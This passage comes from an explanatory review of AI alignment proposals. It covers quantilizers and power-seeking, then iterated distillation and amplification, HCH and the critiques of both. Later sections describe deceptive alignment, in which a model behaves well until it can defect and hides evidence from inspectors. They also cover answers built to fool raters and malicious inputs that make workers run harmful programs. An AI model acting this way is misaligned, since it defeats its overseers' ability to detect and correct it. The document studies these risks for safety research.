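Roughly 2^n plans fit into n bits, so the best of them makes up about one part in 2^n. A quantilizer with q somewhat below 2^−n will therefore do at least as well as that plan, provided its base distribution gives short plans enough probability. Conversely, a pseudo-random number generator can produce a fixed list of plans that resembles a random sample. About one plan in 2^n on the list is in the top 2^−n, so the first of these should appear within a small multiple of 2^n entries, and its position takes about n bits to write down. A maximiser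 can output that position with a short instruction to carry out the plan found there.

The objection compares only scores, while the quantilizer's guarantee concerns harm. Its conclusion that quantilizers are a failure rests on the fact that MIRI researchers had already considered restricting an AI's inputs and outputs and were not satisfied with that as a means of control. If the list contains plans drawn from γ, a maximiser that picks the best of 2^n plans is doing best-of-n sampling, which is subject to the same kind of limit as a quantilizer, so the equivalence is a point in favour of the restricted maximiser. The conclusion is more worrying if the n bits can encode any short computer program, because a short program might start something that people would practically never start, and a base distribution over programs offers no protection based on human habits.

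The equivalence also holds only up to a constant number of extra bits. Ten extra bits barely affect a theoretical claim about performance, but they multiply the permitted harm by 1,024.

A few bits of selection can achieve a lot, as the objection says. Gillen measures optimisation power by the same quantity, the negative logarithm of q. By this measure, a 0.001-quantilizer based on human actions is roughly as intelligent as the smartest person in a thousand, although Gillen warns against trusting that comparison too far.

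### Power-seeking and aspirations

Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* argues that many kinds of agent keep more outcomes available under most goals. In one example, a Pac-Man player can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and there are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. A maximiser survives in four of the six, because two of the three outcomes require staying alive.

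The result for a quantilizer is similar if γ gives the three outcomes equal probability. With q at two-thirds, it picks one of the best two outcomes with equal probability. It always survives under the two orderings that rank death last and has a 50% chance of surviving under the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive.

The proof relies on that even base distribution. Suppose that γ instead gives death a probability of 98% and each fruit 1%. A 0.5-quantilizer will then die at least 96% of the time in all six orders, even when both fruits are worth more than death. So the theorem does not hold for every γ, and a γ based on people might discourage power-seeking. For example, MIRI says a quantilizer is less likely to seize control of resources if doing so would be bizarre behaviour under γ.

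How well a quantilizer limits power-seeking depends on what people normally do. Few hospital managers would seize a power station, but many ask for larger budgets and wider authority. If such requests tend to raise U, a 0.1-quantilizer could make them up to ten times as often. Each success would give it more influence over later decisions, and repetition would make this worse. To stop a quantilizer from building a maximiser, Gillen tentatively suggests penalising plans that gain much more power than the quantilizer is expected to gain.

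Researchers also disagree about how much the power-seeking theorems show for any kind of agent. Turner and Tadepalli state that their results do not prove that people will build misaligned agents that seek power. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading defences of the power-seeking claim, including the theorems, do not establish a version strong enough to support the argument for existential risk. The Pac-Man example suggests one reason for caution, since it gives equal weight to every reordering of the utilities, whereas designers choose a goal deliberately.

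*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* tries to avoid utility functions altogether. It gives the agent an aspiration, which is a goal the agent can meet fully, such as keeping the average wait between two and three hours. Many plans will usually meet it. The project proposes that the agent choose among them by explicit safety criteria, such as how much power or control a plan gives it, rather than at random, on the grounds that dangerous plans may not be rare enough among the plans that work.

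That objection is strongest when the agent picks uniformly among plans. Sampling from a human γ instead could make the dangerous ones much rarer. Explicit criteria are also subject to Goodhart's law, because an agent that always picks the plan with the lowest measured power is optimising that measure. A modest goal can also conflict with human interests. One critic pointed out that an agent wanting only a few trillion paperclips might still fight anyone likely to shut it down. A member of the project replied that the system should reject such tasks, and that aspirations might be necessary for safety but were not a complete plan for it.

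### Setting q and cutting off the top

Taylor's rule for choosing q requires a figure for how wrong the score is on ordinary plans. Gillen proposes using a generalisation bound, an upper limit on a model's average error on new cases of the same kind as its training data. The simplest way to get such a bound is to hold back some examples during training, measure the model's errors on them and add a margin for chance. If the examples are plans drawn from γ, the bound can serve as k. The better the model predicts people's judgments of those plans, the harder the agent can safely optimise.

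In Gillen's version, the agent has a range of possible true values for each plan instead of a single score. The bound limits how surprising the true values are on average, given what the model predicted. Selecting plans can increase this average surprise, shifted to be non-negative, by a factor of at most 1/q. The agent then considers every utility function that satisfies the resulting limit and chooses its plan probabilities to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

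If the bound instead limits the average gap between U and the true utility, as Taylor's did, the best strategy is always a quantilizer. Gillen's bound sometimes leads to a quantilizer with the top cut off. For example, one plan might have an estimated value of 0.80, give or take 0.02, and another 0.85, give or take 0.3. A true value of 0.4 would be extremely surprising for the first plan but only mildly surprising for the second. The worst-case utility function can therefore make the second plan bad without violating the bound, so the agent may do better to exclude it despite its higher estimate. This is a reason to discard particular plans, but not a fixed percentage of them.

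Loose bounds make the method much less useful. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error of a handwritten-digit classifier whose true error was about 1.8%. If the hospital's designers overestimated k by the same factor of nine, using 0.9 instead of 0.1, imitation would have the best guarantee. They would then lose about 3 points per decision compared with the 0.1-quantilizer.

Testing on held-back plans is usually more accurate, but it can miss rare disasters, as an audit of 1,000 plans probably would in the hospital example. If the auditors know that no plan hides more than 1,000 points of harm, a clean audit lets them be 95% confident that at most about 3 plans in 1,000 are that harmful, which still allows an average hidden harm of 3 points. In the four-plan example, imitation has the best guarantee whenever k exceeds about 0.44, so the auditors would need to check about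 6,800 plans without finding any harm before they could justify moving away from imitation at all. If they did not know the largest possible harm, no number of clean plans would be enough. Gillen avoids this problem by assuming that true utility always lies between 0 and 1.

*AISC team report*, an account of a 2023 project on soft optimisation, notes that maximising expected utility is always optimal for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true utility. Such an agent would not need soft optimisation, but some agents' decisions are very sensitive to their initial assumptions.

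One reader of Gillen's post objected that almost every method of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst-case problem, including penalising KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The reader argued that the important question is which worst case best matches the errors that occur in practice. Gillen agreed, but replied that the advantage of this version was a bound that designers could determine without guessing. Another reader raised the temptation to keep lowering q. Gillen agreed, but hoped that designers would be less inclined to change a calculated q than one picked by hand.

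## Iterated distillation and amplification: how it works and the case for it

A quantilizer can only choose among things that people already do. IDA instead gives the imitator a better example to imitate, a person assisted by several copies of the imitator. The assistants improve whenever the imitator does, so the assisted person should stay slightly more capable than the imitator.

### The training procedure

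Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model in training X. They write Amplify^H(X) for the team that H forms with copies of X. To answer a question, H asks a copy of X a subquestion, reads the answer, and then asks another. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes a final answer. X learns to predict that final answer from the original question alone.

A large model needs far more training answers than a person could supply. Christiano and colleagues therefore add H′, a second model that learns to predict H's decisions. H′ only has to learn which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the replies, which should take much less data than learning the whole task. Four processes then run at the same time:

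1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict what H does at each step.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on the questions and final answers that this produces.

H has to contribute throughout training because X's subanswers change as X improves, and an H′ trained only on early records would have no examples of how H responds to good subanswers.

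At first X answers at random, so H ignores it. H can answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X to answer slightly harder questions that break down into easy ones, and X learns those answers too. In the 2018 experiments, where a program played the part of H, this worked almost as quickly as training on correct answers.

### One question from start to finish

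Christiano and colleagues illustrate the method with the task of comparing two designs for a public transit system. The usual kinds of training data are poor for this task, because a model trained on people's judgments would copy their mistakes, and each example based on actual results would take about ten years to collect.

To invent some details, suppose one design is a tram line and the other is a network of express buses. H asks X to compare how useful they are, and X replies that the tram would carry more passengers but the buses would serve the outer districts better. H asks about cost and learns that the tram costs twice as much to build but slightly less to run. H then asks about risks, and X reports that the tram needs a tunnel and that tunnels often open late. Based on these answers, H recommends the buses.

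To reach that answer, H had to decide how much to value better service in the outer districts and how much risk of delay the city should accept. H′ has to learn these value judgments from how H combines the replies, and X has to learn them from the final answers. When similar questions come up, H′ repeats the procedure, and X learns to go straight from the two designs to a recommendation.

X answered each subquestion in a single step, without a team of its own. Its answer on cost could still be good, because "Compare the total cost of the two designs" is also a training question. When it comes up, H divides it into construction, maintenance, disruption to the city, and the trade-off between immediate and distant costs. H then divides the trade-off into interest rates and the returns the city could earn by spending the money elsewhere. X learns the answers at each level separately, so the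 designer has to make sure that the training questions include every kind of subquestion H might ask.

H does not need to read the full designs either. If a design document is a hundred pages long, H can look at small parts of it and keep dividing the question until each piece depends on a few isolated facts.

### AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration

IDA closely resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in October 2017. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) linked the program to a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance without human input. The next day, Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* described it as a proof of concept for a promising alignment strategy.

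AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and estimates which move the program will eventually choose and who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, using the network's estimates to select which continuations of the game to explore. The search usually finds a better move than the network would alone, and the network then trains to predict the search's choice. Improving the network also improves the next search. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, describes the search as an amplification of the network and the network as a distillation of the search.

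Anthony, Tian and Barber had independently developed the same cycle for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They called it expert iteration, in which the slow tree search is the expert and the fast network is its apprentice. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes it as a version of approximate policy iteration, in which a program repeatedly improves its way of choosing actions and trains a model to reproduce the improvement.

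The main difference is that the rules of Go determine who wins. If the network overrates a move, searching further ahead can reveal the mistake. IDA has no such external check, because H's own judgment sets the standard. OpenAI describes expert iteration as reinforcing an existing training signal, and IDA as building one from scratch.

A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that even a game between two terrible players has a winner, so AlphaGo Zero always gets some information from outside itself. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded than IDA and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments. In IDA, the only information from outside the model comes from H, who answers the simplest questions unaided and decides how to combine the other answers.

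Go is also a misleading guide to safety. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, observes that people often judge a Go program without separating its ability from its alignment. A Go program that wins more often is doing more of what its designers want, but a transit adviser could become more skilled and less faithful to the city's interests at the same time. Christiano acknowledges in his post that tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would not preserve alignment. The hope is that letting a well-intentioned model think for longer would preserve it.

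### HCH

If the training worked perfectly and continued indefinitely, X would approach an ideal that Christiano calls HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH*, which Christiano first posted in January 2016, describes a hypothetical person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without limit.

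The definition works only if the questions become simpler. If Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged, nobody ever answers it. If questions can lead back to themselves, several different machines may fit the definition. One reader suggested a machine that answers every question with the same text, which brainwashes anyone who reads it into repeating it. Christiano agreed that designers would have to rule out such solutions and could not rely on a method to find the good one. A tree of fixed depth avoids the problem, because the people at the bottom answer without help.

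The tree grows very quickly. If each person asks ten subquestions and the delegation goes six levels deep, the number of consultations is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111.

At an hour per consultation, this is more than 600 years of full-time work. IDA never has to run the whole tree. Suppose training takes place in separate rounds and X copies perfectly. After the first round, X answers as H would alone. In the second, H consults ten copies of that model, so X learns to give the answers of an 11-person tree. Each further round adds one level and makes the tree about ten times larger, so it reaches 111 people in the third round and 1,111,111 in the seventh. Each training example still takes only one person, or H′, and ten calls to X.

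X learns to approximate the tree's answers but not how the tree produces them. Christiano and colleagues expect X to use its own shortcuts, which they consider important because solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, states that no trained model in the process ever thinks like HCH. The process most resembles HCH during amplification, when copies of the model divide up a task. So even if the tree is trustworthy, X might reach the same answers through untrustworthy reasoning, and might then behave differently on new questions.

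The approximation is also limited by how well the model imitates. Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that training by imitation leads to HCH only with a perfect predictor, which would require unlimited data, model size and training time. A real model cannot store the work of a million people and has to find simpler ways of reaching similar answers.

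### Stronger versions of HCH

In the basic version, now often called weak HCH, people communicate only through short written questions and answers. This rules out some simple tasks, such as sorting a list of a million items, because the list would not fit in a short question. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a nonprofit that studied how people can divide up thinking, describes several extensions. One lets messages contain pointers, which refer to a large piece of data without displaying it. The recipient can open a pointer or pass it on unopened.

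Strong HCH also has pointers to people, which let someone return to the same assistant with a follow-up question or put the assistant in touch with somebody else. Real workers cannot return to an earlier state of mind, so Ought suggests giving a new worker the written record of the conversation each time.

Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* estimates how much difference this makes in theory. It assumes a perfectly trained model and a person who can do any calculation whose length grows only polynomially with the length of the question. The person carries out one step of a long computation, writes down the updated memory contents, and asks the next person to continue. Weak HCH can solve any problem that needs only a polynomial amount of memory, because a person can still copy out that much. Hubinger later proved a stronger result for weak HCH. With pointers, nobody has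 to copy the memory, so strong HCH can solve any problem a computer could solve with unlimited time and memory.

No physical machine could match either ideal on the hardest of these problems. As one reader of the post argued, this also weakens any safety argument that relies on how a perfectly trained model would behave, since nobody will ever build one.

### The safety argument

The case for IDA's safety has the form of a mathematical induction, which shows that something is true at the start and that each step preserves it. It has three premises:

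- The person is trustworthy: H, working alone, tries to give answers that serve the people who asked.
- Amplification preserves trustworthiness: if X is trustworthy, so is H working with copies of X.
- Distillation preserves trustworthiness: if that team is trustworthy, so is a model trained on its answers.

If all three are true, the model after the first round is trustworthy because H is. The second round's team is then trustworthy, and so is the model trained on it, and so on for any number of rounds. This argument is attractive because people who could not assess the final model directly would only need reasons to believe that a single round is safe. The argument is valid, so critics concentrate on the premises.

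Cotra supports the premise about amplification by pointing out that each copy still acts as a human assistant would. But well-meaning assistants can still produce bad results as a group. In Zhu's example, one group wants to raise YouTube's revenue and sets a subgoal of increasing views. Another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, meets the subgoal by counting each view three times. Christiano's plans include ways to reduce such failures, such as combining several unreliable answers into a more reliable one. If each copy is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of five is right about 94% of the time. Copies of the same model will often share mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

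Preservation also has to be very accurate if nothing corrects the losses. If each round kept 99% of what mattered, only about 37% would remain after 100 rounds. Zhu answers that the property to preserve is what Christiano calls corrigibility, which combines an intention to help with great caution about whether one is really helping. A corrigible model that is unsure what its overseers want asks them. Christiano's intuition is that a somewhat corrigible model would want to become more so, which would make small errors shrink over time instead of adding up. If that is right, approximate preservation is enough. But nobody has proved it, and Zhu reports that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the programme without this intuition.

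### Why a team should beat one copy

A safe process is of little use if X stops improving. The capability premise is that H and several copies of X together give better answers than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues note that the team can be inefficient, since X can still learn from it even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one.

They give two other reasons why copies should be easier to organise than people. The copies can work one after another, so tasks that are hard to do in parallel are not an obstacle. Each copy is also trained only to solve the problem it receives, which should avoid the office politics and conflicting interests of human organisations.

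Distillation loses some of each gain because X copies the team imperfectly. Zhu describes the cycle as two steps forward and one step back. If the team is 10% better than X on some measure of quality and copying loses 3%, each round improves X by about 6.7%, and its quality doubles in about eleven rounds. If copying loses 10%, X gets slightly worse. The premise therefore has to be a little stronger than the team being better than X, because the team's advantage must exceed the loss from copying. This must also remain true as X improves, or progress will level off.

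Whether it can remain true depends on whether patient, ordinary thinking can eventually solve any problem. Cotra lists this among the conditions that IDA probably needs: above some threshold of general ability, a person with enough time, memory and similarly able assistants could solve anything that a more intelligent system could. Zhu illustrates the idea with Fermat's last theorem. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ makes progress 100 times slower. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need two billion years. If each person delegates ten subquestions and each consultation lasts a day, a tree with twelve levels of delegation provides more than two billion years of thinking. Reaching that depth would take thirteen ideal rounds of training.

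These figures are guesses, and they assume that people can build on each other's work through written messages without losing much. Christiano gave a more modest estimate when a reader asked what ten levels of people could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Such a tree contains about three million years of work. Christiano thought that, with pointers, this was roughly enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

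### Distillation by imitation or by reward

X can learn from the team in two ways. In imitative distillation, it learns to give the answers the team would give. In reward-based distillation, the team rates X's answers, and X learns to give answers that get high ratings.

The difference matters most for answers that would fool the team, such as a false cost estimate that looks exceptionally careful. Like the falsified arrival times in the hospital example, such an answer stays as rare as before under imitation, but full maximisation is certain to produce it if it gets the highest rating.

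In each round of imitation, the team's answers are the base distribution, and a perfect imitator applies no optimisation pressure to them. Over many rounds X may still move very far from what an unaided person would say, but this happens because of how H combines answers, without selection for a high score. H could reintroduce selection, for example by asking a hundred copies for arguments and keeping the most persuasive. Training with reward applies optimisation pressure directly in every round. An answer that fools the team can return later as a subanswer that H may rely on when rating something else.

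Hubinger shows that the two methods also lead towards different ideals. Imitation leads towards HCH, a tree made up entirely of people, while reward leads towards a tree in which people alternate with models that maximise their approval. The second tree is much harder to analyse because it contains many models, any of which might have learned to game its ratings. If H always has two assistants, the model after n rounds of imitation is in effect copying a group of 2^n − 1 people. A reader of Cotra's summary considered this safe but the reward version unsafe.

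Training on reward may produce more capable models than imitation, because people can often recognise a good idea that they would never have had. A model trained on their ratings can propose such ideas, while an imitator can only propose what the team would. Hubinger notes that the model trained on ratings can also propose convincing but bad ideas, and that if their faults take a long time to emerge, the reward version will look better than it is. Imitation also has a problem once the team becomes much more capable than X. If X cannot fully reproduce the team's answer, its closest copy may not be the most useful answer it could give, as with the robot that stacks blocks too slowly.

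Christiano's own plan combines imitation with reinforcement learning. Zhu says people often mistakenly believe that IDA uses only imitation. Imitation mainly gets each new model started, and most of the assurance of safety is supposed to come from training the model on rewards that the team provides. The team rates each action by how reasonable it seems rather than by its eventual results, which gives the model less reason to pursue long-term plans of its own. The team also asks the model to explain its actions, checks a random sample of the explanations very thoroughly, and heavily penalises any sign of deception. It should be able to do this because the new model is weaker than the team that trains it. But the checks only work if the explanations match the model's actual reasoning. Zhu concedes that nothing guarantees this, and lists getting AI systems to describe their reasoning comprehensibly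 as a major open problem.

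## Objections to iterated distillation and amplification

The induction argument requires that the person is trustworthy and that amplification and distillation both preserve trustworthiness. Critics have challenged all three premises and also doubted that IDA could produce capable models at an acceptable cost. Christiano invited much of this criticism. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Around the same time, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote a long critique, and Christiano replied point by point.

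### Trustworthy workers in an untrustworthy organisation

Yudkowsky's first objection was to amplification. Thousands of decent people could carry out a computer program by hand, each following a simple rule for changing symbols on paper. If the program designed a weapon, none of them would know, so their decency would not affect the result. Letting them break the rules would not help, because none of them could tell which symbols contributed to the harm. Yudkowsky thought the workers in Christiano's tree, who live for a day and see only a small part of the problem, might be in the same position.

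Christiano replied that he was not assuming good parts always make a good whole. In his view, systems become misaligned because something in them selects for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak models that contain no such selection, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing it, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning workers could still reintroduce such selection by searching for the most impressive plans. The commenter eric\_langlois, who won part of the prize, thought workers would be tempted to do this, because an obvious way to use the assistants is to ask repeatedly what an action would lead to and how good that would be.

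The two also disagreed about what careful delegation can achieve without such a search. Yudkowsky asked how the tree could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. He imagined workers who each start the day knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening, and then forget everything. He could not see how they would invent the method except by blindly running a program that understood more than they did. He chose this method because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for an engineer to use it.

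Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than a person who thinks for as long as they like. He expected that even people who each have little time would eventually reach good enough answers, and suggested finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky made different predictions. Experiments in which each person sees part of a problem are a step towards testing those predictions.

Dividing the work can also lose knowledge that people cannot put into words. A translator may know that a phrase sounds wrong without being able to say why, and a worker who sees one word at a time cannot use that knowledge. The computer engineer Wei Dai won the largest share of the prize, $5,000, for related points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. Christiano proposed dividing tasks anyway and accepting the loss of some abilities. This saves the safety argument only if the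 system can still recognise what somebody wants.

### How exact the imitation has to be

Yudkowsky liked exact imitation because it would avoid a problem he called "X-and-only-X". A developer can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, and can train an AI to write programs that pass. It is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy programmer would write only what the programmer would, so the developer would not need that check.

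Copying somebody exactly is harder than outperforming them. Yudkowsky gave the example of Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master. Building a program whose moves a scholar could not distinguish from Shusaku's would be harder than building one that could beat him. By the same reasoning, an AI that could copy a person exactly would probably have to be more intelligent than that person. Developers would then need to trust a very powerful AI before they could use IDA to build one.

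The safety of a less exact copy depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky thinks a copy of Christiano would still be fairly safe if the only difference were that it was five IQ points less intelligent. But a copy that people merely couldn't tell apart from him in conversation might not be, because it could differ in any way that people fail to notice.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his plan did not depend on it. He expected imperfect copies to make many mistakes, but hoped to prevent them from competently pursuing harmful ends. Doing so requires an overseer who can understand why a model chose its answer, and training methods that rule out rare catastrophic failures. Christiano said that if someone proved either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

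### Errors that multiply

Occasional failures become a serious problem when one answer depends on many others. A tree with ten subquestions per person and two levels of delegation has 111 calls. If each fails independently 1% of the time, and any failure spoils the final answer, the tree succeeds with probability 0.99^111, or about 33%. If three copies make each call and the majority decides, a call fails only when at least two of them are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The tree then succeeds about 97% of the time.

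In IDA, failures can also build up from one round to the next, because each model learns from a team that relied on the previous model. The table shows the failure rate when H asks ten subquestions in each round, assuming that H makes no mistakes, copying adds none, and any wrong subanswer makes the result wrong.

| Model after round | Starts at 1%, no voting | Starts at 1%, majority of three | Starts at 5%, majority of three |
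|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 0.3% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 63% | 0.03% | 13% |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | 0.0002% | 39% |

Voting makes failures rarer in every round if the first model fails less than about 3.5% of the time. Above that rate, ten subquestions add more failures than a vote of three removes. A vote of more than three would raise this threshold.

Majority voting works best when there is one right answer, but most useful questions have many acceptable ones. In 2016 Christiano proposed that three copies of an agent discuss a decision and each suggest an action. Each copy then votes for every suggestion it finds acceptable, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy is untrustworthy with a small probability ε, the probability that two or more are untrustworthy is about 3ε². The trustworthy copies still have to recognise each other's good suggestions.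 If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies cannot agree on anything, the failure rate stays at 1%. An untrustworthy copy that is much cleverer than the others could also persuade them. Discussion also takes time away from the task, so the copies become more reliable but less capable.

Checking an answer can help where voting cannot. Aksu (2026) shows in *Odds Law* that passing an independent check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a fixed factor, the share of right answers the check accepts divided by the share of wrong answers it accepts. Suppose the transit adviser's cost estimates are right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. Passing a check that accepts 90% of right estimates and 30% of wrong ones triples the odds to 12 to 1, or about 92%. Passing a second check of the same quality, with independent errors, raises this to about 97%.

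*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that repetition can control errors over a very long task. The system it describes solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system called a small language model repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead. Without voting, a model that erred on 1% of moves would be expected to fail after about 100 moves. By the paper's formula, requiring a four-vote lead would let that model finish the whole puzzle about 99% of the time, if its errors were independent.

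This is good evidence that length alone does not make such a system fail. But the researchers supplied the strategy in every prompt, and each step had one correct move. The transit adviser has neither advantage, because H has to decide how to divide the question and no single recommendation is correct.

### Copies that fail together

All these calculations depend on independent errors, and copies of one model often share mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of AI systems in a mathematics competition, uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth:

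N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. If ρ is 0.3, eight attempts are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and a thousand are worth only 3.3. The study tried telling each attempt to use a different reasoning strategy, but this did not solve the problem.

In the worst case, every copy always gets the same 1% of questions wrong. Voting then fails on that 1% however many copies vote, so the tree with 111 calls again succeeds only about 33% of the time. Aksu proves that voting can never remove all errors if a shared cause sometimes makes each copy more likely to be wrong than right.

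Using different models only partly solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors agree more when the models are more accurate, or share a developer or base architecture. If this holds within IDA, voting may help less as the models improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

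Errors were much less correlated on the puzzle. In two runs on the same 10,000 sampled moves, Meyerson and colleagues found no move that the model got wrong both times. Some shared errors appeared in the full puzzle, and they reduced these by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting. Questions about whether a city should build a tram are probably more like the legal test, where some wrong answers are widely attractive, than like the puzzle.

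### Inputs that make people fail

People also fail together when an input exploits a weakness they share, which challenges the premise that H is trustworthy. A threat, a trick or an unusually persuasive false argument could mislead H, and a good imitator would have the same weakness. Christiano called making such inputs harder to find "security amplification". As an extreme example, he imagined a worker who fails badly on seeing the phrase "not playing solitaire".

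Christiano proposed meta-execution as a defence, in which no worker reads a whole message. One worker might see a single word and answer questions about it, while another works out how the words fit together from abstract descriptions. An attacker would have to get the workers to produce the dangerous phrase themselves, rather than just send it, even though they choose their wording partly at random. Christiano hoped each round would multiply the difficulty of an attack. In *Universality and security amplification*, he restated the aim as keeping every query a worker sees simple enough that all queries at that level of complexity are safe.

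In a comment that won $3,000, eric\_langlois argued that small queries would not protect the group as a whole. Workers who can answer general questions can probably carry out any computation between them. A malicious input could therefore describe a harmful program and get the workers to run it, one innocent-looking step at a time. Hackers already do something similar when they build an attack from fragments of a victim's legitimate code. eric\_langlois credited William Saunders with the further point that workers who see less may also be worse at recognising malicious inputs. Christiano later added a note to his proposal that meta-execution could not work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

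### A model with goals of its own

A distilled model that gives the team's answers for its own reasons might also have its own goals. For example, it might give good answers in order to get people to rely on it. In goal misgeneralisation, a model learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unwanted behaviour elsewhere. A model that understood its situation might even behave well deliberately until it had an opportunity to do otherwise, which is known as deceptive alignment.

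*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* warns that a model that plans internally may have an objective that differs systematically from the one its designers trained it on. Adding acceptable behaviour to the training objective gives only a weak guarantee about average behaviour on cases like those seen in training. If a model misbehaves only in a situation that arises once in a million questions, a test of 100,000 questions would miss it about 90% of the time, but over 1,111,111 questions there would be about a 67% chance of the situation arising at least once. Voting would not help, because every copy would have the same goal. The same model would also advise H in the next round.

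Christiano considered this one of the likeliest reasons why aligning machine learning systems might turn out to be impossible. In early 2018 he discussed three kinds of remedy:

- An adversary can search for inputs that make the model fail, but it may miss some that the world later supplies.
- A mathematical proof can cover every input, but it needs a precise definition of unacceptable behaviour.
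- Researchers can examine the model's internal workings, but if they keep training away the faults they can see, only the ones they cannot see may remain.

He still had some hope for the last of these. A dangerous failure requires a model to use its intelligence against people, and training makes a part of the model intelligent only if that part does something during training. Researchers who could interpret the model's internals well enough might therefore find the dangerous part by watching the model work on ordinary training questions.

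Hubinger reaches a similarly conditional verdict on imitative amplification, the version of IDA that trains by imitation. He asks separately whether HCH, the ideal it aims at, is safe and whether training would produce a model that pursues that ideal. HCH is a tree made up entirely of people whose instructions the designers control, so he thinks there is reasonable hope of making it safe, although the people could adopt a bad policy by accident. One worry is that some ideas might spread through the tree because they are good at spreading.

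Hubinger suggests that H inspect the trained model, with help from its predecessor, every time the training target changes. The inspections have to be frequent because a model that is already deceptive may hide the evidence. H's team is always at least as strong as the target that the model learns to imitate. But the model could still become stronger than its target by finding a more efficient way to produce the same answers, and even a weaker model might be able to hide deception more easily than the team can detect it. Hubinger therefore suggests checking for a simpler property that would rule out deception, such as choosing answers by how closely they match HCH rather than by their consequences. Another version makes H's estimate of the risk of catastrophe part of the training itself, to prevent deception before it develops.

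### A snapshot of a person, or a person who learns

Most of the objections so far grant that a model can learn to do what a person does in a day. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes questioned whether imitation can capture what a person does over weeks. He was replying to another researcher, Cole Wyeth, who had proposed an iterative scheme that relied on pure imitation being safe. Byrnes argued that imitation captures a snapshot of what somebody knows, but not how they gradually come to understand something new. If he is right, one step of distillation would lose an ability that later steps could not recover.

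Byrnes illustrated this with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. Suppose researchers train AlphaZero from scratch to an Elo rating of 2,500, about the level of a grandmaster, and save every stage of its progress. They then train a second model to imitate that progress, freeze the second model's weights, and run it to see whether it can continue improving to 3,500, far above any human. Byrnes was confident that the second model would fail. Wyeth agreed about present methods, but expected a future imitator to succeed if it could play about as many games as AlphaZero had.

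Byrnes argued that an imitator will fall behind the person it imitates unless it can keep learning. But the safety of imitation may then no longer apply, because later learning can change the imitator's behaviour. For example, an imitator that learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts will soon stop being kind if it then trains to raise its score. Wyeth wanted to avoid this by having the model imitate how people learn as well as what they do, and saw no fundamental reason why that should be much harder than getting any AI to keep learning. Byrnes asked why anyone would then need an iterative scheme, when they could run a million copies of a trusted person at 100 times normal speed. Wyeth answered that perhaps no imitation would stay faithful for the equivalent of a thousand years, and that people would eventually want abilities beyond the human range.

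Byrnes made the argument more specific in the discussion of his follow-up post, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He imagined giving several linear algebra textbooks to a language model whose training data never mentioned the subject. He predicted that the model could not answer hard questions that went beyond the books, however long it reasoned in writing. His reasoning was that understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and a model with fixed weights has to work all this out again for every word it writes. One commenter replied that the model could write itself explanations that made each idea quicker to grasp the next time. Byrnes thought such notes would just be another textbook. He acknowledged that nobody had run the experiment.

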